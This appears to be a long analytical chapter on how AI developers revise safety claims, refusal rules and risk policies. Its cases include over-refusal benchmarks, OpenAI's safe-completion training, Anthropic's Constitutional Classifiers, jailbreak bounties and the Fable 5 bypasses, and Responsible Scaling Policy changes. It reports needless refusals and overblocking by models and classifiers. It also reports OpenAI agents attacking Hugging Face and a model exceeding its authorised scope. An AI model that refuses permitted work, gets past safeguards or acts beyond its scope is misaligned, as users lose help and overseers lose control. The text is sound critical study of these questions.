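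Harm depends on circumstances, so the results of applying a rule about harm can change even if no one edits the rule. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) measures what an attacker gains beyond the tools already available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would get a high rating. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but a developer's record can improve just because other companies' models have caught up. A safety claim based on this scale therefore needs to state the date and the tools used for comparison.

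### Needless refusals

There is a strong case for rewriting rules that are too strict. A chatbot that refuses everything is useless, yet it gets a perfect score on a test that only counts harmful answers. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and they test for it with innocent prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, which means stopping a program. Two well-known collections of such prompts are XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, and the later OR-Bench.

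These older tests no longer separate current models very well. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models each received 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, 5,914 of them harmless. The classic over-refusal tests were "close to saturated", meaning the models had little room left to improve. Developers may have solved over-refusal for prompts of this type, or the models may have become familiar with the prompts.

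Over-refusal remains common elsewhere. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that accept spoken requests, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Every model's average rate fell when the testers added a written description of the background, so the models had been making poor use of the context. The benchmark also combines over-refusal and under-refusal in one score, on which three models averaged below 50 and six more averaged between 50 and 60.

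A developer can avoid rewarding either extreme by making a two-sided claim. Suppose the invented developer claims that its chatbot

1. gives harmful help on at most 1% of prohibited requests, and
2. refuses at most 5% of permitted ones.

Consider the claim that a chatbot refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. A chatbot that refuses everything satisfies the first part but violates the second, while one that answers everything satisfies only the second. Evidence that would falsify either part would falsify the whole claim.

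A claim that limits both harmful answers and needless refusals rules out more test results than a claim that limits only one. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 prohibited and 1,000 permitted requests, and the developer agrees to withdraw the claim if there are 20 or more harmful answers or 70 or more needless refusals. There are 1,001 × 1,001 possible pairs of counts. The limit on harmful answers alone allows 2.0% of these pairs, and the limit on refusals alone allows 7.0%. Together they allow only 20 × 70, or 1,400 pairs, which is 0.14%. These percentages show why passing both tests is harder than passing one, but they aren't probabilities, because some counts are much more likely than others.

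The two-sided claim also gives the developer less reason to move the boundary. When the developer reclassified the 200 prompts, 22 answers stopped counting as harmful, but 178 refusals began counting as needless. A developer that had promised to limit both would have gained nothing. It could still get around both limits by creating a grey area in which the chatbot may either answer or refuse, and moving the awkward prompts there. The developer should therefore state in the claim how large the grey area is and which requests belong to it.

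### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to consider whether its answer would be harmful, rather than whether to refuse the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse outright. They give two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic device. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Either the details were dangerous and o3 should not have given them, or they were not and the refusal was needless.

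OpenAI changed both the rule and the training. Under its old policy on illegal activity, models had to refuse requests for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, as well as requests that closely resembled these. The new policy forbids answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model may now give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft, but not detailed guidance. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

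During training, each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

These scores are invented for illustration. A complete but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the problem and suggests a safe alternative might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the most helpful answer that stays within the policy.

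OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. It compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and it compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the experimental pair, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, but results on malicious prompts were about the same overall and slightly worse for those about illegal activity. Other differences between o3 and GPT-5 therefore probably explain part of the gap between their safety rates.

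In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts also rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with useful alternatives scores up to 3, so a model trained to offer alternatives was bound to do better.

Graders still scored safety by comparing each answer with the content policy, and they had to label it safe or unsafe even in borderline cases. OpenAI had rewritten part of the policy, so the problem in the invented example could arise here too. If the graders applied the new version, they were judging o3 by a rule it hadn't been trained to follow.

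Human reviewers provided a check on this. OpenAI showed them answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without showing them its policy.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: old training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers used their own definitions, so a changed definition can't explain their verdicts. They clearly preferred the new answers, although the improvement in safety was modest and general reviewers may miss dangers that a specialist would notice. A grader that also worked without the policy found GPT-5's mistakes milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These results don't depend on accepting the new rule,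 so a developer needs this kind of evidence when it rewrites a rule.

### Changes to published rules

Companies also revise their published general rules. Anthropic's usage policy for its Claude models binds users, so Claude may refuse something the policy allows, but the policy affects what counts as misuse. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced several changes that took effect on 15 September 2025 and affected the rules in different ways.

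Anthropic had banned all lobbying and campaign content. Because users complained that the ban also stopped policy research and civic education, it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that target particular voters. It explained what it was changing and why, so nobody should mistake a later fall in political violations for better behaviour. It also added a section prohibiting attacks on computers and networks, which gave critics more rules to hold it to.

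Anthropic said that its new wording on law enforcement didn't change what was allowed. Outsiders can test that by giving the same 100 borderline cases to two groups of reviewers, one with the old text and one with the new. If the groups disagree much more than two groups with the same text would, the rewording changed the rule.

The last change is harder to classify. Anthropic requires extra safeguards, such as human oversight, for some legal, financial and employment uses. It said it was "clarifying" that these requirements apply only when consumers see the output, not in dealings between businesses. If the requirements previously covered those dealings, this was a new exception. ConductAtlas, a website that monitors companies' terms, detected a later change to the policy in October 2026.

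OpenAI's equivalent for the models themselves is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a February 2025 revision allowed more discussion of controversial topics but kept the restrictions on concrete harm. This narrowed the prohibited class. OpenAI put the text and some of its test prompts in the public domain, and said it would publish later versions without a blog post for each.

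According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 added principles for conversations with teenagers and a section on being clear about the model's abilities, removed "outdated guidance" for older models, and made "a few other small changes". Readers can't tell from that description whether the removed guidance had made any difference. But an evaluator with both versions of the text can grade the same stored answers under each and count the verdicts that change.

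### Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the most thorough published tests of a refusal rule concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited content, and uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. The list might permit recipes for mustard but prohibit recipes for mustard gas. This constitution is separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave.

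The main question was whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many prohibited requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports three tests:

- In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none got detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions with a single technique. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.
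- An improved version faced 10,000 computer-generated attacks. They succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.
- In a week-long public challenge, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions. Four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

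The public challenge refuted any claim that the system had no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had to judge which of the four successful attempts were universal, but it applied guidelines written for the contest, explained its reasons and paid for all four.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of these classifiers. It reports the number of high-risk findings, which are techniques that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The table includes these counts and the figures for the final system from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

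| System | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The observed rates improved, but the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

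Anthropic reports that needless refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic, but the 0.38% figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant, so the reduction is less certain than it sounds. Reporting both kinds of error is still much better than reporting one, because readers can see that Anthropic didn't get the extra protection by increasing needless refusals.

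No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers used in sequence. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the programme's result that no universal jailbreak existed.

### The dispute over Fable 5

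Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Amazon researchers also found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone.

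Observers disagreed about what had failed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says that the safeguards were meant to ensure that nobody could use the model to create cyberattacks, and that people had bypassed them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the reported jailbreak narrow and said that no tester had found a universal one. One successful attack can refute the first claim without refuting the second. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another reported bypass, which Anthropic said wasn't a real jailbreak. That reply is fair only if the developer had already defined what counts as a real jailbreak.

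Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic regards a jailbreak that reaches only this margin as minor. The margin makes sense as engineering, but it weakens the safety claim because neither a blocked request nor a successful jailbreak within it counts against the safeguards. If the classifiers block a harmless request there, they are working as intended, and if a jailbreak gets the request through, little harm follows.

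After restoring access, Anthropic published detailed lists of the cybersecurity requests it meant to block or allow. The lists give critics something definite to test, but they also raise a question about a case in the Amazon report, in which Fable 5 wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic called this routine defensive work, partly because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Its lists make an exception for finding flaws that other models can already find, but they classify developing exploits as high-risk without a similar exception. Anthropic could answer that a demonstration isn't a usable exploit, but it should then define in the lists when a demonstration becomes one.

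Anthropic also patched the failure by training a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests, but did not say how many more.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its rules. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the original filters were. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to permit more harmless uses and then retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests that the system passed to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

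That helps people who want to understand their blood tests, but it is little evidence about safety. The number would fall if the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, but also if it had become less sensitive. Anthropic says that the new version still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests, but doesn't say how often. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by testing both versions on the same held-out sets of harmless and harmful requests. If the new version blocked far fewer of the harmless requests and just as many of the harmful ones, the rewrite would have made the classifier more accurate.

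## When the risk threshold or safety policy is changed

The hypothetical developer's last possible reply is to leave the test, the chatbot and the refusal rule unchanged and announce that a failure rate of up to 3% is acceptable. The 30 failures in 1,000 that refuted the old claim are consistent with the new one, although nobody has learned anything about the chatbot. Meehl's index would hardly change.

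To call a chatbot "acceptably safe" is to claim both that its failure rate is below some limit and that the limit is low enough. If customers make 100,000 such requests in six months, the old claim allowed up to 1,000 answers that help a thief, and the new one allows 3,000. The test result that would make the developer withdraw the claim also has to change. A rule about as lenient as the old one would reject the 3% claim at around 46 failures, so a chatbot with a true failure rate of 4% would pass about four times in five.

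A higher limit can still be right. Suppose the developer chose 1% because it assumed that 30% of these answers lead to a theft, and bank records later show that only 10% do. The number of thefts is

requests × failure rate × share of harmful answers that lead to a theft

Under the old assumptions, the developer tolerated 300 thefts (100,000 × 1% × 30%). Under the new ones, it still tolerates 300 (100,000 × 3% × 10%). The developer's reason for the change adds a claim that could be proved false, because anyone with the bank records can check the 10%. If the developer instead defends 3% as "the industry norm" and the share is still 30%, it tolerates 900 thefts, and the account owners are worse off.

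### Claims and commitments

Company safety policies contain both claims, which are true or false, and commitments, which are neither but which the company can keep, break or withdraw. The two often appear in the same paragraph. The statements in the table are invented.

| Statement | Kind | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model cannot yet do X." | Claim | The model does X |
| "Once a model can do X, we will not release it without safeguards Y." | Commitment | The company releases such a model without Y |
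| "Safeguards Y keep the risk acceptable." | Claim | People cause serious harm with the model in spite of Y |

If the developer redefines X so that fewer models qualify, the first statement becomes easier to defend and the second applies less often. If the developer weakens Y, it can keep its commitment more easily, but the third statement becomes harder to defend.

Popper's question about theories can be applied to commitments by asking which actions they rule out. For example, "We will not release it without Y" rules out any release without Y. If the company may rewrite the policy whenever it likes, the commitment rules out a release without Y only if the company has not announced it in advance. This weaker commitment still gives the public a warning. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust,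 a group of outside trustees who help oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but there is no notice period, so the company could change a rule on the morning of a release.

### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the first version matched capability levels with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

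The changelog in version 3.4 covers nine versions. The table gives the main changes to the conditions for stronger safeguards or a pause.

| Version | Before | After | Anthropic's reason | Nearest major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Run tests named in advance | Make a case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
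| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and adapt without help requires stronger safeguards | Such a model requires further evaluation | At the level first chosen, this ability did not need the safeguards | As above |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next level before building models at the present one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds do not fall into neat groups | Five weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
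| 2.2, May 2025 | Protect models against most insiders | Leave out sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Do not train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay only in certain competitive situations | One company's pause may make the world less safe | The same month as Claude Opus 4.6 |
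| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold: the model significantly helps expert teams | The model can replace a scarce specialist | The new wording tracks the threat better | Two weeks before Claude Fable 5 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold: progress is twice as fast as expected without AI's help | It is also twice as fast as the best earlier stretch | The old wording could count steady progress as runaway progress | A month after Claude Fable 5 |

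The dates of revisions are weak evidence on their own, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any revision will fall near a release. It matters more whether a revision changed the verdict on a model the company was about to release.

Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.0 added a threshold for AI research, and version 2.1 added one for help to state weapons programmes. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in its published risk reports. But most of the additions since 2025 concern reporting and oversight, while the rules that could have stopped a release have mostly become looser or more dependent on judgement.

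Version 2.0 shows why a policy change can be hard to score. It replaced Anthropic's promise to run particular tests with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough from danger. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is stricter in principle, but it also removes the definite result that an outsider could have pointed to. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too quickly for the board to approve them in advance. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise number.

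The change concerning models that copy themselves is easier to defend. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, but had set it too low. If a company could never correct such a mistake, it would have a reason to keep its next policy vague.

### Eight days before Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 as its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees under a foreign government's control. The new version, 2.2, excluded all state-compromised insiders, and also sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

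Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, it feared that many people would get access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, it feared sabotage by the AI system itself, which requires no theft.

The first reason has a gap, since one thief who publishes a model gives everybody access to it. Neither reason refers to anything Anthropic discovered that month, so the company could have given both in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers the standard covered. Both may still be sound. But the claim "our security meets the ASL-3 standard" ruled out less on 14 May than on 13 May, because it no longer ruled out that a sophisticated employee could steal the model.

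Outsiders can't tell from the changelog whether Anthropic changed its mind about guarding against insiders or ran out of time to do it. They could have told if Anthropic had added a sentence on whether its security would have met the old standard.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this nine months later. In the wording of version 3.4, Anthropic now commits itself in three situations:

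- It has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
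- It has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

Nothing on this list requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation it had in mind when it made the change. In that situation, Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning and describe the competition in a risk report, and to get approval from the board and the Trust if its argument relies heavily on the risks that others impose anyway. To show a breach, an outsider once had to show only that Anthropic had trained a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but must now also show what Anthropic knew about its competitors.

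Anthropic mainly argues that the public faces the total risk from all developers. If one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. A pause lowers the total risk only if it removes more risk than it adds by leaving the field to less careful companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's next model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The developer should continue if pausing would raise the risk from its competitors by 2 percentage points, but stop if pausing would raise that risk by 0.2 points.

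Nobody has measured d, and the company that would lose money by pausing has a reason to estimate it on the high side. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it thought it likely enough to prepare for. Under the policy, Anthropic may proceed unless it has evidence about its competitors that obliges it to wait. It could instead have kept the pause as the default and allowed an exception when it had evidence that d was larger than r.

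Its other argument is that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review*, a news report on version 3.0, reports the argument that a model can come close to a threshold without anyone being able to say whether it has crossed. Even a critic of the change, the blogger thezvi, grants in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous the models were, especially in biology. A pause that depends on an unclear threshold will come at an arbitrary moment or never. That is a reason to make the threshold clearer, but it doesn't by itself favour making the pause conditional on competitors.

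Anthropic's change to its safety policy raised the question of whether it had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post admits that Anthropic could easily have given the impression that it had bound itself not to change course. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead".

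thezvi replies that people relied on the promises, and that Anthropic's withdrawal makes it harder for anyone to trust the next set, including governments and other AI companies. He does give Anthropic credit for announcing the change before acting on it. In a second post under the same title, thezvi calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", whose central principle is trust.

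These positions are more compatible than they sound. The warning in the old policy entitled Anthropic to withdraw the commitment, so it did not strictly break it. But people who had chosen to work for the company, or to defend it, because of the pause still lost what they had relied on. GovAI notes that policies like this one became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. This partly supports Anthropic's hope that a voluntary policy could lead to binding rules, but it also gives many more people an interest in the policy's contents.

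A company can revise its policy and still protect the people who rely on it if it applies each revision only to systems it has not yet assessed. The hypothetical developer could adopt the 3% limit for next year's version and still withdraw its claim about version 4.2. If it can't wait, it can at least publish the verdict under both limits. The drawback is that the developer must sometimes follow a rule it now thinks is mistaken, but only for one model.

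Version 3.0 did introduce some statements that can fail. Anthropic now publishes dated safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and publicly grades its progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of a February 2026 goal, which was to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Anthropic did the grading itself, but readers can use the original wording to check that it didn't lower the target.

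### A threshold that moved both ways

The May 2026 amendment to the weapons threshold rules out more in one respect and less in another. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The present wording makes the threshold easier to reach by requiring only that the weapons be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But it also makes the threshold harder to reach, because the model must now be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

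Two weeks after the change, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it had not crossed the new threshold. The first statement is quite close to the old threshold's test for help, but the old threshold also required far worse damage, so Mythos 5 might not have crossed it either. Readers can't tell from the new verdict alone, and Anthropic could have given a verdict under each wording with little extra work.

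### The test for automated AI research

Anthropic's most contested threshold concerns AI systems that speed up the development of AI. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that probably has to do with automation. The second route has several conditions:

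1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
2. The rate is also twice that of the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
3. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

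Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Because progress compounds, if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

The second condition was new in July 2026, and the fourth had previously required only that greater acceleration "could" follow. As an invented example, suppose models would now improve by 6 points a year without AI's help, their best earlier rate was 10, and they are actually improving by 13. The old test required 12 points, so the models would have met its first condition. The new test also requires 20, so the claim "we have not reached the threshold" now rules out less than it did.

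Anthropic's reason is substantial. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but if AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of research, progress may stay steady for years. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from the report's figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In a separate investigation, METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (Indian Express) reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores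 had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed", as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

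The estimates are close to 2 and the interval extends well to either side, so they don't establish whether the rate is above or below 2. The verdict therefore depends on whether Anthropic must show that the rate is below 2 or critics must show that it is above 2. In 2024 the policy explicitly placed the burden of proof on the developer. The current test applies "if we determine" that the conditions hold, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the risk assessment.

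On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company's explanation that it based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that this model has probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card refers to a single model and the prospectus to the company's research as a whole.

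The word "expect" in the policy made this early determination possible. That is useful because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waits for the scores may act too late. But outsiders can't check the expectation. The prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it foresees or when, so no later observation would clearly show that the expectation was wrong. That is tolerable when the forecast leads to more caution, but the same kind of forecast would be a poor reason for declaring a threshold *not* met.

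The consequences of a determination about future models are also unclear. Anthropic must seek a full outside review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Such a determination may leave no existing model in that category. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

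In an earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi predicted that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The July revision, which made the test harder to meet, seems to support this prediction, though it came first. The November determination is evidence against the prediction, because Anthropic declared the revised threshold met when it could have kept disputing the figures.

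### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay the first stage of its next model's training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

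This is evidence that a company may pause even without a binding commitment to do so. Anthropic had already written in version 3.1 that it might pause in situations its commitments didn't cover. But no rule required the delay, so nobody could have accused Anthropic of a breach if it had carried on. Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, which leaves the company to judge whether that progress is enough.

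He also called for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. This resembles the commitment Anthropic gave up in February, except that it would bind everyone. It is consistent with Anthropic's argument about competitors, because d shrinks if competitors have to stop too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

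### OpenAI's framework and the Astra models

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risks were graded medium or below with safeguards in place. The revision of April 2025 kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other policies, so evidence that a model was highly persuasive could no longer count against a claim that it met the framework's requirements.

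The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This came ten months before Anthropic made its own pause depend on competitors. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. An unannounced adjustment would break the commitment to public acknowledgement, and outsiders could in principle discover it.

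OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company would revise its safety policy. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it named Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model.

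The designation was an admission against OpenAI's commercial interest, and in August the company treated doubt as a reason for caution rather than waiting for proof. Under the framework, the "Critical" label sets the safeguards a model needs and does not mean that the model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. The safety claim therefore became a claim about what Astra's safeguards would stop, rather than about what the model could do.

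With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, a bad result changed the release decision, while the standard apparently stayed the same. OpenAI had planned a public release for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its predecessor had never gone beyond its target in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, so the episode also supports Popper's rule that a modified system must be tested anew.

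OpenAI had published no pass mark for these tests, so outsiders knew that 6.1 had done badly but not how much better a successor would have to do. *AI #196*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November. To show that it had repaired the fault rather than become more willing to accept it, OpenAI would need to publish both models' results on the tests that 6.1 failed and the limit it had applied to each model.

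## Keeping and auditing a record of amendments

To judge an amendment, an outsider has to know what the developer claimed before the test, what it changed afterwards and what else it tried. Companies sometimes leave one of these out. OpenAI published no pass mark for the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 without saying whether it would have met the original. A dated record that begins before the first test would fill such gaps.

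### A procedure

A developer or an auditor can follow these steps for any safety claim:

1. Before the test, register the claim, the test items (or the method for writing them), the grading rules and the result that will count as a failure. Registering means giving a dated copy to someone outside the company, who keeps it.
2. At the same time, fix the date by which the developer will withdraw the claim if it fails.
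3. After a bad result, log every amendment before making it, with the date, the reason and the result that prompted it.
4. State a prediction that the amended claim makes and the old one didn't, and say what result would show that the amendment is mistaken.
5. Score the old and new systems under both the old and the new versions of the test, rule or threshold.
6. Test the prediction on held-out items that nobody used in making the amendment.
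7. Ask someone with no stake in the result for a verdict, and show them the amendment before they learn what it does to the score.

The withdrawal date limits how long the other steps can take. The invented developer promised to withdraw its 1% claim after 20 failures in 1,000, but it may reasonably want to check the test first. It could allow itself 14 days to find a fault in the test that brings the count below 20, and mark the claim as disputed in the meantime. If it finds no such fault, it withdraws the claim on the fifteenth day. It can keep repairing the chatbot after that, but the repaired version needs a new claim.

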